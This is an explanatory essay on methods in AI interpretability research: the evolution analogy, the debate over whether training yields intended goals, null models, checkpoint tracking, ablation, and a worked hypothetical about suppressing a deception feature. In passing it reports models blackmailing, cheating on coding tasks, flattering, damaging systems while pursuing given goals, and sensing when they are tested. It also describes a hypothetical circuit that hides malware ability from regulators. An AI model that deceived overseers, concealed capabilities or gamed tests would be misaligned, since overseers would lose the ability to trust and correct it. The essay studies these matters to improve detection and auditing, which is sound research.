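Chance plays a bigger part in evolution than in training. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with an advantage of *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times out of 100. Gradient descent doesn't rely on random mutations to find improvements, though chance still enters through the random seed. If a weight makes no difference to the loss, gradient descent doesn't change it, so its random initial value can remain unless developers penalise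 large weights.

Neural networks also differ from organisms in that they don't develop from an embryo. A gene affects behaviour by influencing how a body grows, and a change in growth often alters several traits at once. Training has no growth stage, so it lacks this source of by-products, though it has others, such as interference between features.

People also design much more of an AI system than the comparison with evolution suggests. They choose the architecture and the data, and after a language model has learned to predict text, they train it further towards a character they have in mind. Anthropic, for example, has published a long description of the character it wants Claude to have.

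In this respect, developers are more like animal breeders than like natural selection. Breeders know what kind of dog they want, but they don't write its genes, and selecting for one trait can change others. Developers can likewise aim for an honest assistant without knowing which mechanism will make its answers honest.

### Evolution as an argument about AI goals

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that AI developers won't get the goals they train for. They argue that it will be hard to predict what a powerful AI will want, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow large colourful tails. They think the AI's preferences are extremely unlikely to match ours, however people train it.

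In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject this argument. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts the network itself. They compare evolution to training a learning algorithm that then trains a network, and conclude that unexpected results from evolution reveal little about direct training.

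They think human learning is a closer parallel, because it also changes the connections that produce behaviour. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too. They write that in this case you do get what you train for.

Barnett and colleagues are right about the genome, and their point considerably weakens the analogy with evolution. But even direct control of the weights doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended goal, as the maze-solving agent and the models trained on insecure code showed.

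The comparison with human learning is also imperfect, because a child adopts a culture's values with a brain that evolution has already shaped for living among other people, while a network starts from random weights. The success of human upbringing therefore doesn't show that training will instil values in the same way. Learning from human writing may make up for some of this difference, but that claim needs its own evidence.

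They also disagree about what existing models show. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and antisemitic outbursts as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are all distinctly human, and rare. But people have done so many things that almost any misbehaviour could count as human, so a theory of "human drives" is also hard to refute. Human-like drives would not make a system safe either. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be disastrous.

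Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of poisoning them. They complain that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, much as Gould and Lewontin complained about adaptive stories. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theory, but the cookie example isn't quite fair, because we know much more about why colleagues bring cookies than about why a model gives a friendly answer.

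The security incidents of 2026 don't clearly support either side, since the models did unwanted damage while pursuing a goal people had given them.

Experiments on networks already show that training can produce goals nobody intended, so the comparison with evolution isn't needed to establish this possibility. The argument would need evidence of how often this happens in very capable models and how far their goals would differ from the intended ones. Examples such as ice cream and peacocks can't provide this evidence, because they come from evolution, which is a different process from the one that trains networks.

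### Which lessons carry over

The biologists' warnings about explanation don't depend on how selection works, so they also apply to networks. A structure can be useful without having arisen for that use, and a pattern can look purposeful without any pressure behind it. Trott, in *Are Neutral Models Useful?*, gives an example from linguistics. Short words tend to have more meanings than long ones, which looks like an efficient reuse of easy words. But when researchers randomly generated vocabularies that followed the sound patterns of real languages, the short words had even more meanings. Real languages may therefore be under pressure to avoid giving one word several meanings. Comparing a trained network with randomised copies of it guards against the same kind of error, which is to infer a purpose from the pattern alone.

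Facts about what evolution has produced are a poorer guide. Animals have separate organs and Thompson's evolved circuit was tangled, but neither fact shows whether neural networks have modules. Researchers who study networks also have less excuse than biologists for accepting a plausible explanation without testing it. Biologists can rarely rerun evolution to check whether a trait would have appeared without the pressure that supposedly produced it. With small networks, researchers can often run this check by changing the data or the loss and training again. They can also follow a structure as it develops, as Naomi Saphra has urged.

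## Which habits of reasoning fit a learned system better?

Researchers can study a network without first deciding whether it has tidy parts, using methods that would reveal such parts if they exist and expose a mistaken belief in them if they don't. The seven habits below help with this. Each guards against a mistake that is easy to make when picturing a network as a designed machine, and each has a drawback.

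### Compare with a null model before naming a purpose

The randomised copies of BERT and Pythia described earlier are *null models*, versions of a system that lack whatever the researcher hopes to find. Without a null model for comparison, researchers can easily mistake a pattern that comes from the method or the data for a part of the network that serves a function.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the descriptions predicted where the feature would be active. In the larger models, the descriptions often worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained ones. But training had changed the features in ways this standard score did not capture.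 Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They held some of its weights at or near random values, and it still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. On a test of precise edits to the model, it scored 0.73 and the fully trained one scored 0.72. The baselines were only partly random. One let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of thousands of dimensions. High scores are therefore poor evidence that the features are real, though the features may still be meaningful.

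This habit usually takes little compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each autoencoder, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists null models that need a single run of the network, such as randomising one block of layers. For ablations, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares each targeted removal with the average of ten random removals of the same size. Choosing a demanding null model is harder. A half-trained copy, for example, is a stricter comparison than a random network.

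### Treat one model as a sample from a population of runs

Some attention heads in BERT link words according to grammar. In "the bird builds nests", one head connects "builds" to its subject and another connects it to its object. These heads seem to explain how BERT handles grammar, and pruning them did more damage than pruning other heads.

A researcher can test this explanation by measuring the heads and the ability in many training runs and checking whether they vary together. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports that, among 25 BERT models, those whose heads followed grammar more closely did not reliably have a lower loss or do better on a grammar test. Someone who studied only one model would have found both the heads and the ability, and could easily have assumed that one produced the other.

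The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that the heads are useless, because the runs may not have differed enough to reveal a connection. A small number of runs also leaves a lot of uncertainty about how common a mechanism is. If it appears in all of ten runs, as many as 26 per cent of possible runs could still lack it, at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. With 25 runs, the figure is 11 per cent. Almost no one can afford to train the largest models more than once, so researchers who study them usually have to limit their claims to the one model they have.

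### Look at earlier checkpoints

*Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra's essay in The Gradient, proposes that researchers repeat their analysis of a network on several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Saphra thinks researchers who study only the finished network make a mistake similar to one Europeans made about cuckoos. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest, and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Ignoring how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved made it difficult to see that the host was being tricked.

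For the grammar heads, observing training was more informative than comparing finished models. In three new BERT runs, the heads abruptly began to follow grammar after about 20,000 steps. The loss dropped sharply at the same time, and scores on the grammar test jumped soon afterwards.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed individual features through the training of two Pythia models. They trained one dictionary on 32 checkpoints at once, which gave each feature a separate vector at every checkpoint. The vector's length showed how strongly the feature was present. Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the features' directions turned almost at right angles to their earlier ones. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation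 was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

One task was to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features for phrases like "near the desk". After that, three different features were each the largest contributor at some point in training. A researcher who looked only at the last checkpoint would have credited whichever feature contributed most at that point.

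Saphra says that checking a few checkpoints adds very little work, which is true if the developer has saved and released them. Tracking features as Ge and colleagues did is more demanding, because the memory and computing time needed grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

### Keep "is used for" apart from "exists because of"

The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. The markings seem to help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the parasitic cuckoo finch, though scientists first assumed they were camouflage. Some of the best evidence comes from host species that spread to islands without such parasites, where their eggs gradually lost the elaborate markings. This shows why the markings persist, which we could not learn by watching a bird use them.

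Ablation tests whether a finished network uses a part. To learn why the part exists, a researcher has to change the training, as Saphra and colleagues did with the grammar heads. The jump in grammar scores came earlier when they encouraged the heads to follow grammar, and the scores stayed poor when they prevented the heads from doing so throughout training. So the heads seem to matter for learning grammar, whether or not the finished model depends on them.

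The two questions can have different answers. Saphra compares some parts to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. A network might stop using such a part but become so entangled with it that removing it still does harm. A part can also be unnecessary in the finished network but essential during training, as webbing for gliding may have been in the evolution of wings.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and its side effects can make the result hard to interpret. Briefly preventing the grammar heads from forming at the start improved BERT's training, so even the claim that the model needs them from the beginning would be wrong.

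### Remove parts together and by degrees

Removing one part at a time can hide redundancy, and removing a part completely can hide a gradual response, as the graded ablations of true-or-false judgements showed. Researchers can avoid both problems by removing several parts at once and by weakening a part in steps.

Ge and colleagues ranked features by their estimated contribution to a task. They removed progressively more features, starting with the top few, and separately removed everything except the top few. The first test shows whether performance depends on those features, and the second shows whether they are enough. A few tens of features, out of 98,304, were consistently enough to disrupt or restore performance on their tasks.

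The number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and testing each pair at five strengths per feature takes 10,875 experiments. Researchers therefore have to rank the features first and test only the most promising combinations, so they can miss features that matter only together.

### Predict new cases before explaining old ones

It is easy to find a story that fits known results, so a better test of an explanation is to write down what it implies for new inputs or interventions, along with a pass mark, before trying them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this test to tools that describe a model's internal state in words. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may sound right and still be false, so the paper suggests giving it credit in proportion to how many correct predictions it makes about what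 would happen if that state were different.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a project that set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody could quietly weaken a claim that missed its threshold. Three of the project's most useful results came from failures. In one, late in training, a popular shortcut for estimating the effect of replacing an activation gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects.

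Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks that more than one rule could solve perfectly. The rules gave different answers only on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues successfully predicted which rule each model would follow from its attention patterns on familiar inputs alone. Ablation then showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. A pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of a behaviour without causing it, as a fever is of an infection. Such patterns can help people monitor a model's behaviour, but may not give them a way to control it.

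The main drawback is that researchers need new cases whose outcomes they can check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that forecasts of unfamiliar behaviour are especially valuable where labelled data is scarce, but that is also where they are hardest to check.

### Report how much the explanation leaves out

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a completeness test in which the researcher replaces every internal value outside the explanation with a value from a baseline, such as unrelated inputs. One way to score the result is:

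share explained = (score with only the explained parts − baseline score) / (full score − baseline score)

If the full model scores 3.5, the baseline scores 0.5, and the explained parts alone score 2.9, the explanation accounts for 80 per cent of the behaviour.

An autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in a set of activations and still miss most of the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The most common were present in about one in 16 examples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may well depend on a rare feature.

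One drawback of reporting the gap is that a large one makes a paper less impressive. The size of the gap also depends on which inputs and interventions the researcher includes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that no choice is right for every purpose, but that researchers should state theirs.

### A claim about a deception feature

Suppose a team instructs a model to lie in some conversations and finds a feature that is more active when the model lies. Suppressing the feature lowers the share of deceptive answers from 40 to 4 per cent. The team announces that it has found the model's deception feature and that suppressing it makes the model safe. The table shows the questions a researcher with each habit would ask, with invented results.

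| Habit | Question for the team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Does suppressing random features of similar strength also reduce lying? | Yes, to 30 per cent |
| Population of runs | Do other training runs have this feature? | Three out of five do |
| Checkpoints | When did it form, and what did it respond to then? | Early in training, to stories about liars |
| Use and origin | Does the feature exist because it helps the model to deceive? | Unknown, because retraining costs too much |
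| Joint and gradual removal | What happens at half strength, or with a second feature suppressed too? | 33 per cent at half strength, 1 per cent with both features suppressed |
| Prediction | Will lying stay below 10 per cent for two new kinds of lie? | Yes for false product claims (7 per cent), no for misleading omissions (38 per cent) |
| What is left out | What do the remaining lies have in common? | Most are about the model's own abilities |

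After these tests, the team can still say that suppressing this feature greatly reduces two kinds of false statement that people prompted this model to make. In the original test, the reduction was 26 percentage points larger than from suppressing random features. The team can't call it *the* deception feature, because a second feature contributes and misleading omissions hardly change when this one is suppressed. The team also has no evidence that the feature exists for deceiving people. Its early response to stories suggests that it may represent lying as a topic.

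The claim about safety has the least support. The tests used lies that models were prompted to tell, and deception detectors that work on prompted lies often fail on lies a model learned in training. The remaining lies, which are about the model's abilities, could also be the ones that matter most in a safety test.

Suppressing the feature could even do harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes three hypothetical circuits that conceal information. One hides from regulators the model's ability to write malicious software, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. A method that looks only for concealment could flag all three, though only the first should be removed. The team would also need evidence about its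 own model's aims to show that the model deceives strategically.

The smaller claim is still useful, because the team could use the feature as a lead in an audit, or as one of several safeguards if it tested the safeguards together.

### Where should researchers look?

These habits leave open whether to start with neurons, broad patterns of activity or the training process. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the mechanistic approach mistakenly treats networks as clockwork. They regard networks as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can only grasp an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would leave out the unusual cases where risks often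 arise.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the field's record poor. One team spent months on DeepMind's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model and found components involved in a task, but their explanation of those components became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind's sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down using *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

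Their argument about size is convincing against attempts to explain a whole model at once, but weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, which may involve only a small part of the weights. They also argue that individual components reveal little because models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, but other layers may be compensating. Their description of the returns as "roughly nonexistent" is hard to reconcile with the audits in which sparse autoencoders helped teams find a planted objective. Top-down methods need the same checks, since a direction labelled "honesty" may track obedience instead.

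Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that researchers should study complex networks more like organisms than like artefacts, but come to the opposite conclusion. Biologists explain organisms by dividing an activity into steps, finding the parts that carry out each step, and putting the system back together to check. Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to do the same, and think they can find out how far a given network can be divided only by trying. They admit that the work is slow and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They also count representation engineering as a mechanistic method, so the two sides disagree partly about which methods to call "mechanistic".

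Williams and colleagues likewise reject the idea that studying mechanisms means starting with the smallest parts. A nerve cell's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and results from a smaller one, the opening and closing of channels in the cell. They argue that there may also be several useful ways to divide a network into parts, and no single true one. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes haven't necessarily failed when they find different features. But researchers could choose the division that favours their conclusion, so they should state what the division is for before they see the results.

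Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect general laws of training, which they call *learning mechanics*. One example concerns the size of the steps in gradient descent. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step of size η changes the distance to the bottom as follows:

new distance = (1 − ηc) × old distance

If the curvature c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, this happens once the curvature exceeds 20. In many real networks, the curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it, because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps training from breaking down. We can predict this behaviour without identifying any parts of the network.

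Simon and colleagues accept that such laws are too low-level to explain by themselves what a feature means. They compare their field to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their theory could help by showing when training produces the structure that interpretability researchers assume, such as circuits confined to a few components. Researchers could then predict separability instead of assuming it, but so far this is only a goal.

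In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real problem, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only if those fail. It still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a practical test at the end. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which simply adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complicated methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the new hope as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and using other techniques to fill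 the gaps.

One reader of the post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that practical tests also need null models, because a method can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to the explanation it gives. The pragmatic approach is probably best at exposing methods that don't work. It is less helpful for failures nobody has seen yet, because researchers first have to guess what a suitable test would look like.

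### When the design picture is a good first guess

The curve detectors in image-recognition networks are among the best cases for treating a network as if it had been designed. Kästner and Crook describe how researchers traced about 50,000 weights across five layers and explained in a few sentences how the network combines simple edge filters into lines, and lines into curves. One of the researchers then followed this description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded to images much as the trained one did. This is a much stricter test than labelling neurons, because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

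Two things made it easier to reason about this network as if it had been designed. Curves are made of shorter lines, so the task has natural steps. The developers had also designed the network to apply the same detectors everywhere in an image, so the researchers didn't have to look for a separate mechanism at each position.

Imagining how an engineer would design a language model can also suggest what to look for in one. An engineer who wanted a model to continue repeated sequences would first need something that keeps track of the previous word. Ge and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, features for the previous word formed between about training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most features for continuing repeated sequences formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

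It can also help explain strange mistakes. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons that responded to both pictures and written words, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

In all these cases, the researchers studied a narrow behaviour with recognisable steps and could check the proposed parts against something else. Deception is much less suitable for this kind of analysis, because it may not involve any fixed set of steps.
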